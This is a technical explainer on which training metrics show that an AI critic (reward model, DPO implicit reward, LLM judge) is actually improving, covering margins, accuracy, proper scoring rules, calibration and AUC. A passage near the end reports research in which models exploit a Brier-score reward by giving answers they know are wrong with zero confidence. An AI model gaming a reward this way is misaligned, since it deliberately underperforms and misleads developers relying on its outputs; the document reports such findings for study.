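# Which training metrics show that an AI critic is getting better

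## What an AI critic is and what its training logs record

An AI critic is a model that evaluates the output of other models. Some critics give an answer a score, some pick the better of two answers, and some write comments on an answer's errors. Where human judgment is slow, expensive or unreliable, developers use critics to pick the best of several drafts, filter data, help human reviewers and train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers and a critic learns to predict those comparisons. The developer then trains a second model, the policy, to write answers that the critic scores highly, and the policy may learn the critic's mistakes as well.

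The critic has to be trained first, and during training the software keeps a running log of the loss, the accuracy, the average scores of good and bad responses, and the gap between those averages. Whether an improvement in these numbers shows that the critic has become a better judge depends on what each number measures and which examples it is calculated on, though developers often treat the improvement as proof.

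### Four kinds of critic

Most modern critics start as language models, which are neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token.

An explicit reward model is a language model with one extra output layer that produces a single number, the score for a response to a prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which the model reads the prompt and response together and a small linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score.

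Direct preference optimization (DPO) yields a critic with no extra layer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, and showed that the trained model contains an implicit reward. Like an explicit reward model, this implicit reward assigns a number to a prompt and response, but it does so by comparing the probability the trained model gives the response with the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that explicit and implicit reward models can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in the formula for the reward.

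A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text. It receives instructions, a question and usually two responses, and writes a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt, which tells the model to ignore the order and length of the responses and allows a third letter for a tie. Developers can also get a numerical score from the judge's token probabilities. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses the log of the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict token "A". Razin and colleagues describe a variant in which the judge receives a single response and the reward is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes".

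Finally, some critics write critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI that takes in a question and an answer, mostly computer code, and writes comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. Its output contains no score, so contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught a known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. *Critique-RL* (2025) also separates a critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the helpfulness of its feedback. Some critics combine these forms. Those in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) assess machine-learning proposals criterion by criterion and then give a verdict.

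*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) both call reward models that output a bare score "discriminative" and those that write text "generative". The label "discriminative" is confusing because it describes the model's architecture, and a model with that label may still be very bad at telling good answers from bad ones.

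### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Most of this training uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are rarely so clear. The label may record a majority among several raters. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either use one rater or publish only the aggregate. When only the aggregate is published, a pair that split the raters almost evenly looks the same as a unanimous one.

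To turn such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength p, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If one writes each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, and divides through, the formula becomes

P(chosen wins) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

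The reward difference in the brackets is called the reward margin. A margin of 0 implies a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 implies 0.73, and a margin of 3 implies 0.95.

Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. In practice the software minimizes the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

with natural logarithms throughout. A pair with no margin costs 0.69. The cost sinks toward zero as the margin grows, and a pair that the critic ranks the wrong way round by 3 costs 3.05.

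This loss does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, and Rafailov and colleagues note that adding a different amount for each prompt doesn't either. A rise in average reward from 2 to 4 during training is therefore no evidence by itself that the critic is improving, and scores for answers to two different prompts need not be comparable. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the TRL page on explicit reward models, describes an optional penalty that pulls the scores toward zero. The penalty corrects drift in the scores but adds no information about quality.

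### Where the implicit reward comes from

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of ordinary RLHF: find the model π that earns the highest average reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a prompt x and a response y, this problem has a known exact solution:

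π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high-reward responses. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so both responses in a pair share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of each reward is β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], the implicit reward. Putting it into the loss above gives the DPO loss:

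loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

The implicit reward measures change since the start of training. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are usually identical, so the log starts with rewards and margins of zero and a loss of 0.69, however good or bad the starting model's judgment is.

### One pair worked through

Suppose β is 0.1, the TRL default. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so even short answers have large negative values.

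| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, after training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −80 | −75 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected | −100 | −110 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin is 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5. The implied probability that the chosen response wins is σ(1.5), or 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. Two thirds of the margin comes from lowering the rejected response's score.

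Chen and colleagues rewrite the same margin as the gap between the two responses under the trained model minus the gap under the reference model. Here the trained model favors the chosen response by 35 and the reference model favors it by 20, so β times the difference is again 1.5. The reference model therefore had this pair in the right order before DPO began.

If the reference model instead gives the chosen response −100 and the rejected one −80, and training moves them to −95 and −90, the changes are again +5 and −10, so the rewards, margin and loss are the same as before. But the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. The pair therefore counts as a success in reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, but as a failure in ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Chen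 and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because people sample text from the trained model and not from a ratio of two models. For someone who uses the implicit reward as a critic, though, reward accuracy describes the critic's verdicts.

### What the libraries print

Hugging Face lists the following statistics for DPO, along with others such as the learning rate. Each one below is an average over many pairs, and the last column shows what the first worked pair would contribute.

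| Logged statistic | What it computes | Worked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log σ(margin) | 0.20 |
| Chosen reward | β × change in the chosen response's log-probability | +0.5 |
| Rejected reward | β × change in the rejected response's log-probability | −1.0 |
| Margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | Share of pairs in which the chosen reward is higher | 1 |
| Log-probabilities | Log-probability of each response under the trained model | −75 and −110 |

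For explicit reward models, TRL logs the loss, the accuracy, the margin, and the minimum, mean and maximum scores. It doesn't log response log-probabilities, because these models score text instead of generating it.

The reward columns record scaled changes in log-probability, not probabilities, which puzzles newcomers. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *DPO*, a user reported chosen rewards as high as +15 and rejected rewards as low as −35 and asked what they meant. If the user had kept β at 0.1, a reward of −35 meant that the log-probability of the rejected response had fallen by 350. A margin of 50, the gap between those two extremes, corresponds to a win probability that differs from 1 by about 10⁻²², which is more certainty than any set of human labels could justify.

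Definitions also vary between libraries, sometimes without notice. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* prints a sample log from step 50 of a run, with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is about 0.021, ten times the logged margin. The example command sets β to 0.1, so the software may have multiplied by β a second time. The larger figure is the correct one, because the same log reports a loss of 0.684, and an average margin of 0.0021 could not produce a loss below 0.692.

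Smaller differences in how metrics are defined also matter. Hugging Face's description of its log-probability entries suggests an average over tokens, whereas the DPO loss uses the sum, as the DPO chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Anyone recomputing rewards from a log has to check which one the software printed. *DPOMetric*, from the Twinkle library, makes the recalculation easier by also logging the reference model's log-probabilities. For a tie, Razin and colleagues give half a point in reward accuracy, Hugging Face gives none, going by its wording, and Chen and colleagues count it as correct in ranking accuracy.

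### Training batches and held-out pairs

Every statistic in the table can be computed on the batches of pairs the model is training on or on held-out pairs, which the developer sets aside and never trains on. TRL computes the statistics on both only if the user supplies an evaluation set and a schedule. The schedule defaults to "no", so a user who changes nothing gets a figure from the training batches every ten steps and no held-out figure. In the Thinking Machines log, the accuracy of 0.57 is not labeled "test". The only entry with that label is "nll", or negative log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts text.

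Training accuracy has some value as evidence during the first pass through the data. The software scores each batch before updating the model on it, so the pairs are still new to the model and accuracy on them is close to held-out accuracy. From the second pass on, the model has already trained on every pair, so high accuracy may reflect memory. Both TRL trainers default to three passes. Lambert reports that one pass is most common for reward models, to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. Even in a single pass, accuracy can mislead if pairs share prompts. The raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs from a single prompt. Lambert notes that scattering such pairs through the dataset makes a reward model overfit.

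Training figures are also noisy. With TRL's defaults on one device, each logged point covers ten batches of eight, or 80 pairs. If a critic's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error on 80 pairs is about five percentage points, so a rise from 66% to 74% between two logged points may be due to chance.

A developer wants to measure discriminative skill, the ability to rank better work above worse on cases the critic did not train on. This skill is always relative to a set of cases, which must be stated. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models on one preference dataset and then tested them on several others. The implicit ones did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of familiar material, but comparably or better on mathematics and code, so which type is the better critic depends on the cases. McAleese and colleagues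 reported CriticGPT's results separately for bugs that contractors had inserted and for bugs that a reviewer had already found in real model output. The bugs already found by a reviewer are typically easier for people to spot.

*Verify Less, Evolve More* states its claim about skill in the right form, with an explicit task and the same examples, kept out of training, at each stage. On these roughly 1,500 examples, a critic based on the model Qwen-3.5-9B scored 49.9% before training, 62.4% after learning from written critiques and 66.7% after a further round of reinforcement learning.

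Many training logs include no held-out evaluation. In the exercises that accompany his book, which he presents as learning material rather than tuned recipes, Lambert has readers watch whether the reward margin grows. He lists a small held-out evaluation as a useful contribution for someone to add. But the margin can grow without any gain in the critic's skill, and the other logged metrics need to be checked for the same problem.

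## What scoring-rule theory says about margins, accuracy and loss

A critic that scores two responses also forecasts which one a rater will prefer. If it scores response A higher than response B by m, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the rater will prefer A as p = σ(m). Once the rater has chosen, the margin, the accuracy and the loss are three ways of grading the forecast. Scoring-rule theory, which grew partly out of weather forecasting, shows which grades a forecaster can raise by overstating its confidence.

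### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Let q be the true probability that a rater prefers A, which is often well below 1 because raters disagree. A rule is proper if no forecast p has a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory back through Savage's 1971 work to McCarthy's 1956 theorem. Under an improper rule, a forecaster can improve its expected score by stating a probability it has no grounds for, so a better score is poor evidence of better forecasts.

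Log loss is strictly proper. The forecast costs −log p if the rater prefers A and −log(1 − p) if the rater prefers B, so the expected cost is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The derivative of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is negative when p < q and positive when p > q. The expression therefore has a single minimum at p = q.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

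q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot influence the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore also strictly proper.

For a critic, this means that each pair has a best margin, m = log[q / (1 − q)], which minimizes expected log loss. Here q is the share of raters who would prefer A. If three quarters of raters would prefer A, the best margin is 1.10, and a margin of 5 is worse even though it also favors A. This applies to both explicit reward models and DPO, since both train on log loss. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this property to connect DPO with Savage's theory.

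Savage's theory also derives proper rules from convex curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The penalty for a forecast is the height of the curve above its tangent at the forecast, measured at the outcome, 0 or 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) lists the curves for the common rules. The parabola t² gives the Brier score, and t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives log loss. Both curves bend everywhere, so each forecast has a different tangent and different penalties.

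Accuracy comes from a V-shaped curve with its corner at one half. All forecasts above 50% share one tangent and therefore one score, which makes accuracy proper but not strictly proper. If 75% of raters prefer A, a critic that puts the probability at 51% and one that puts it at 99% both have an expected accuracy of 75%, so exaggeration doesn't change a critic's expected accuracy here.

Accuracy also fixes the threshold at 50%, which suits a user who considers both kinds of error equally bad. Suppose a developer uses a critic to block harmful outputs and considers missing one nine times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then block any output with a probability of harm above 10%, and accuracy at the 50% threshold may be a poor measure of how well that works.

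### Why the mean margin is improper

The logged margin is +m if the rater agrees with the critic's preference for A and −m if not. Its expected value is

qm − (1 − q)m = (2q − 1)m.

For any q above one half, this expected score grows with the margin m without limit, so no forecast is best, and any margin larger than the honest one scores higher. If 51% of raters prefer A, for example, the honest margin is 0.04 and its expected score is 0.0008. The expected score rises to 1 at a margin of 50 and to 100 at a margin of 5,000. Log loss penalizes this exaggeration, since its expected value rises from 0.69 at the honest margin to 24.5 at a margin of 50.

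The mean margin partly reflects skill. If the critic favors the wrong side, 2q − 1 is negative and a larger margin lowers the score. But once the average over a dataset is positive, doubling every margin doubles that average without changing any ranking.

The closest match in the statistical literature is the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a pair, if one outcome has true probability q and the forecaster gives it probability p, the expected score is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, which is highest at p = 1 whenever q exceeds one half. Gneiting and Raftery show, for forecasts of continuous quantities, that this score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

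*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has language models play a game in which they earn points according to their stated confidence. The main version uses a logarithmic rule, and the proof that it is strictly proper is sound. But the paper also wrongly calls a symmetric alternative strictly proper. Under that rule, a right answer earns as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence loses. If that amount is s(c) at confidence c, and the answer is right with probability q, the expected score is (2q − 1)s(c). This is the mean-margin formula again, so whenever q is above one half, the highest permitted confidence gives the highest expected score.

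A similar problem arises when developers train a judge by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge samples its verdict from its own probabilities, the expected reward is linear in those probabilities. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among fixed options, says this reward trains the answer but not the probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will cause overconfidence. Both describe the same fix, subtracting from the reward the probability the judge gave to its verdict. This reduces the reward more for more confident verdicts, and the average update then follows the gradient of the Brier score, up to a constant factor.

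### Three critics on four pairs

Suppose three critics judge four pairs each. The "scaled-up" critic has the margins of the "moderate" one multiplied by four.

| Critic | Margins | Mean margin | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Scaled-up | 4, 4, 4, −4 | 2.0 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Uneven | 10, 10, −1, −1 | 4.5 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.27 |

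The uneven critic has the lowest accuracy but by far the highest mean margin, because its two very confident successes outweigh its two mild failures in the average. Someone who saw only the mean margin in a log would rank this critic first.

The moderate critic correctly gets the best log loss, because its margin of 1 is very near 1.10, the ideal margin at an accuracy of 75%. The scaled-up critic ranks the pairs just as well, but its loss is worse than the 0.69 of a critic that gives every pair a margin of zero. Nearly all of that loss comes from a single pair, where it assigned a probability of 98% to the wrong answer.

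Log loss is also lower for the uneven critic than for the scaled-up one, although the uneven critic ranks fewer pairs correctly. So loss can fall from 1.02 to 0.66 while accuracy falls from 75% to 50%.

The Brier score reverses that order. Two strictly proper rules agree on the ideal forecast but may disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain this with Schervish's result that nearly every proper rule is a weighted mixture of scores like accuracy, each with a different threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, so it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong verdict at a margin of 4 has a log loss of 4.02, but the Brier score of a single pair never exceeds 1.

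In their example of forecasting solar flares one day ahead, the Korean Space Weather Agency beat Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but had an infinite log loss because it gave zero probability to something that then occurred. The economist Reinhard Selten thought an infinite penalty for such an error was unacceptable. Log loss may still be the right rule for a critic whose scores control an automatic process.

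### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The scaled-up critic's loss mixes a good ordering of the pairs with badly exaggerated confidence. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). A short note titled *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives his result by comparing the scores of three forecasts:

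- the issued forecast;
- the recalibrated forecast, which replaces each issued probability with the frequency at which the event occurred when the forecaster issued that probability;
- the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the event, issued every time.

Reliability is the issued forecast's score minus the recalibrated one's. Resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated one's, and uncertainty is the score of the base rate. It follows at once that

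score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

For the Brier score, reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Despite its name, lower is better, because it measures error. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, and depends only on the cases.

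Suppose that each critic's pattern of margins holds over a very large set of pairs and that the better response is equally often A or B. The base rate is then 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25. The moderate critic gives the response it favors a probability of 73% and is right 75% of the time. Its reliability term is about 0.0004 and its resolution is (0.75 − 0.5)², or 0.0625, so its Brier score is 0.188. The scaled-up critic gives the response it favors a probability of 98% and is also right 75% of the time. Its resolution is the same, but its reliability term is 0.054, which raises its Brier score to 0.241.

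Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the split holds for every strictly proper rule and any finite number of outcomes. In log loss, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, or how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the label. The loss is 0.693 − 0.131 + 0.001 for the moderate critic and 0.693 − 0.131 + 0.456 for the scaled-up critic.

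Resolution is the component closest to discriminative skill because it depends on how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, not on their stated probabilities. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather prediction, note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of forecasts with perfect calibration and no resolution. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster says 50% every time. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart and said 90% for one and 10% for the other would have a resolution of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.09 instead of 0.25.

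Bröcker gives another reason to treat resolution as a measure of information. If one forecaster could statistically imitate another's forecasts by adding random noise to its own, it has at least as much information about the outcome as the other. Bröcker shows that it also has at least as much resolution. Its total score may still be worse, because poor reliability can outweigh that advantage.

This happened with real solar-flare forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues measured discrimination at 0.052 for the Dublin forecasts and 0.035 for the Korean ones, and the Korean forecasts had the better Brier score only because they were better calibrated. If both were recalibrated, Dublin would have the lower, and so better, Brier score, at about 0.159 against 0.176. Both figures are slightly optimistic, because decomposing a score on a finite sample overstates what recalibration can achieve, according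 to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*. A developer who chose between two critics by held-out loss alone could likewise discard the one that better separates good work from bad.

The uneven critic shows, however, that resolution isn't quite the same as skill. It is always right at a margin of 10 and always wrong at a margin of 1, so anyone who knew this could get perfect verdicts by reversing those at the small margin. Murphy's resolution is therefore 0.25, the maximum. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a version that allows only recalibration that keeps the forecasts in order, which lowers the figure to 0.125. That is still twice the moderate critic's, because the uneven critic is both certain and correct on half of the pairs. A user who acts only on confident verdicts would be better served by the uneven critic, whatever its accuracy.

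### AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination directly. It is the chance that a randomly drawn good case scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order, such as multiplying every score by four or converting scores to probabilities, leaves it unchanged.

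For the critics above, one can compute AUC by treating pairs that A won as the good cases and pairs that B won as the bad ones. On the large set, all three critics have an AUC of 0.75. The moderate and scaled-up critics must match because they differ only in scale. The uneven critic reaches the same value despite its 50% accuracy because AUC covers every threshold and the critic's most confident forecasts are never wrong.

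AUC is a more natural measure for a critic that scores single answers as right or wrong. Unlike accuracy on preference pairs, it compares answers to different prompts, whose scores may not be on the same scale if the critic was trained on pairs. A critic with high accuracy within pairs may therefore have a much lower AUC over all answers.

The statistician David Hand objected that AUC in effect weights the possible thresholds differently for each model under test, which makes it a poor measure of overall performance. Prati and Johari (2026) add in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that AUC need not be a proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the discrimination part of the Brier score, which, like AUC, is unaffected by rescaling and can be read directly as the improvement over the base rate after recalibration.

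### From the ideal optimum to a training run

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only when the predicted probability matches the true frequency of the label. A training set usually contains each pair once, with one label, so the label's frequency in that sample is 100%. The training loss on the pair then keeps falling as its margin grows, even if a quarter of all raters would have chosen the other response. Strict properness therefore does not protect against memorized labels unless the loss is computed on held-out pairs.

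The theory also assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, but a judge that states its confidence in its own verdict partly controls whether the verdict is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation for models that answer a question and state a confidence. If the negative Brier score is the only reward, a model can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and a stated confidence of 60% gets −0.24 on average.

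Tan and colleagues report that models do learn to exploit such rewards on practical datasets. Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes q², where q here is the chance of being right. But if the designer also doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes 2q² − q. This is negative for any question the model would get right less than half the time, so a deliberate error again has the higher expected reward on those questions.

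All proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but the choice among them may still affect what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five strictly proper rules. The researchers trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and wrote eight forecasts per question. Training then made the forecasts that scored above the average of those eight more likely. Each of the five runs lasted 200 steps, and the runs differed only in the reward.

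Besides log loss and the Brier score, the researchers used the spherical score, which makes the linear score proper by dividing it by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two scores came from a family that lets the designer choose which thresholds matter. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The researchers also left out two common parts of reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a rescaling of rewards within each group, because either would have changed the scoring rule's incentive.

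In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over ten bins.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
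| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, but much of the gain did not come from better discrimination. With the log reward, calibration error fell by more than half while AUC rose by less than two points. Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides the improvement into less bias, less random noise and more information about the outcome. For the log-trained model, these lowered the Brier score by 6.1%, 2.6% and 1.3% of its starting value. For the Brier-trained model, they lowered it by 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7%. So a model's strictly proper score can improve substantially, even on held-out questions, while the model gets only slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

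The differences between the rules are harder to establish. The runs had the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation, because average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens. The main comparison also had only one run per rule. When the researchers trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and both groups had an average AUC of 0.7395. The log-trained models still had better log loss in every run, and the Brier-trained models still had an estimated advantage in information. But AUC ranged from 0.733 to 0.752 among the three Brier-trained models, a wider spread than among the five rules in the table. The table's ranking by AUC may therefore be due to chance.

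## What reward margins measure and why they can grow without skill

In DPO, a pair's reward margin is β times how much the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses has changed since training began. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. At a β of 0.1, a margin of 1.5 means the gap has moved 15 nats in favor of the chosen response. The gap will move this way when a critic is learning to judge, but it will also do so for several other reasons.

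### β, response length and training time

β is a constant that the developer sets before training. A movement of 15 nats counts as a margin of 0.15 if β is 0.01, 1.5 if it is 0.1 and 75 if it is 5. Researchers do use values this far apart. Chen and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 10, and Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, got their best result on one task with a β of 5. Margins from two runs are therefore comparable only after dividing each by its β.

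β also affects how fast the margin grows. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive the growth rate under plain gradient descent and find that it contains β squared, because β appears once in the gradient and once in the definition of the margin. Doubling β at the same learning rate would then make the margin grow four times as fast at first. Most developers use optimizers that rescale the gradient, so in practice the factor is probably closer to two.

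Length affects the reward margin because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both good and bad responses by 0.05 nats. A chosen response of 300 tokens gains 15 nats and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 5, so at a β of 0.1 the margin is 1.0. The critic now assigns a 73% probability to the chosen response being preferred, although it has learned nothing about quality. Chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, as Chen and colleagues note, so this uniform shift would raise the average margin on a typical dataset.

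Margins also grow simply because training continues. With one fixed label per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss. The simplest case that Im and Li's formula covers is a single pair with one-token responses, where only the last layer is trained. In that case, the time needed to reach a margin m is proportional to eᵐ + m − 1. Growth slows but never stops, and reaching a margin of 4 takes 2.6 times as long as reaching 3. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards tend toward infinite size.

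Hiss and colleagues found that margins kept growing after performance stopped improving. They trained a small Qwen model on long sums it usually got wrong, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked the two solutions at random in one run, and in the other used the model's own judgments to pick the best correct solution and the worst incorrect one. Margins grew until the end of both runs, but the share of sums solved leveled off halfway through the first run and three quarters of the way through the second.

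Some labels are also easier to fit than others. In another experiment, on grade-school math problems, Hiss and colleagues used pairs in which both solutions were correct and had different scorers decide which was better. The largest margins came from a scorer that preferred the solutions the model had written with the most certainty. Training on labels from a larger Qwen model produced smaller margins but the best model, which solved 75.5% of test problems, against 71.2% for the model with the largest margins. These experiments tested models that solve problems, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

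### Two pairs with the same margin

The example pair from the first section had a margin of 1.5 at a β of 0.1. Here it is as pair A, next to a second pair with the same margin.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | +5 | −10 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −10 | −25 |
| Chosen reward | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Rejected reward | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 1.5 |
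| Loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In pair A, the chosen response is about 150 times as likely as before training. In pair B, it is about 22,000 times less likely, and the margin is positive only because the rejected response's likelihood fell even more. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it is the same for both pairs.

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability. It is common, and work by Pal and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. Lan (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* that empirical studies show DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both responses by different amounts. A likely reason is that two responses to one prompt often share words and ideas, so an update that makes one less likely tends to affect the other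 too. In Lan's example, both responses are good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1, but DPO still lowers the second one's probability because the label records only which response was better.

Displacement is bad for a model that has to write the chosen response, but it doesn't affect a critic that only has to choose between the two responses in pair B. The critic still picks the right one, with the same confidence as in pair A.

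This becomes a problem for a critic when it scores a third response. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so if training lowers the probability of some responses, it must raise that of others. Every response that gains probability has a positive implicit reward, while the chosen response in pair B has a reward of −1.0. The critic therefore ranks these other responses above the one that people preferred, although no label compared them and they may be better or worse. Chen and colleagues warn that the probability may move to undesirable text unlike anything in the training data.

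A log of the chosen reward shows whether this is happening, which the margin cannot do.

### Pairs that were already in the right order

Chen and colleagues studied which pairs account for the growth in margins. They used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses, with three random seeds per model. During training they tracked 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model had given the chosen response the higher probability and whether the current model did.

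The loss fell and the margins grew throughout, except on pairs where the model lost a correct ranking. But the order of the responses hardly changed. When the validation loss reached its minimum, the usual point to stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. That figure is from a Pythia run that the paper presents in detail, and the other models and seeds showed the same pattern. Most of the margin growth came from pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

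Published models show equally little change. On HH-RLHF test pairs, ranking accuracy went from 46.7% before DPO to 46.1% after it for Tulu 2 7B, and from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr 7B. Chen and colleagues could not establish which datasets many of the models they tested were trained on, so these pairs may have been unfamiliar. The figures are below 50% partly because longer responses usually have a lower total probability. When Chen and colleagues averaged over tokens, the four figures rose to between 49.5% and 51.8%, still close to chance.

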